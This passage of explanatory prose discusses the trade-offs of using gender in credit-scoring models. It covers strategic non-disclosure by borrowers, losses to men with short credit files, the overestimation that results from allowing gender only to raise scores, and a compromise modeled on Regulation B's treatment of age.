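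Most lenders would probably have too few nonbinary borrowers to estimate their repayment rate. A lender could give them the blind score of 88.8% and offer it to anyone who preferred not to state a gender. Men with short files would then gain by not answering, while women would gain by answering. Once borrowers realized this, nearly all those who did not answer would be men, so the accurate score for the group would fall to about 84% and nonbinary people would in effect be scored as men.

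Men as a group would lose from accurate gender-aware scores wherever they repay less often than women with the same features. Coots and colleagues predicted that men's approvals on the American platform would fall by about half a percentage point. Individual men could lose much more. With an 88% cutoff, the short-file lender would approve everyone under the blind model but refuse all 40 men with short files under the gender-aware one, including the 16 who always pay their rent on time.

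A legislature could try to avoid lowering men's scores by letting lenders use gender to raise a score but never to lower one. Scores would then be too high overall. The lender would expect 90.7% of people with short files to repay, but only 88.8% would, and it would have to recover the losses through higher interest rates or a higher cutoff for everyone.

If gender could also lower scores, some women would be worse off, such as those with three or more children in the European car-loan data. Regulation B offers a compromise in how it treats age, which a model may use but not to penalize the elderly. A similar rule for gender would protect these mothers, but then only men's scores could fall because of their sex.
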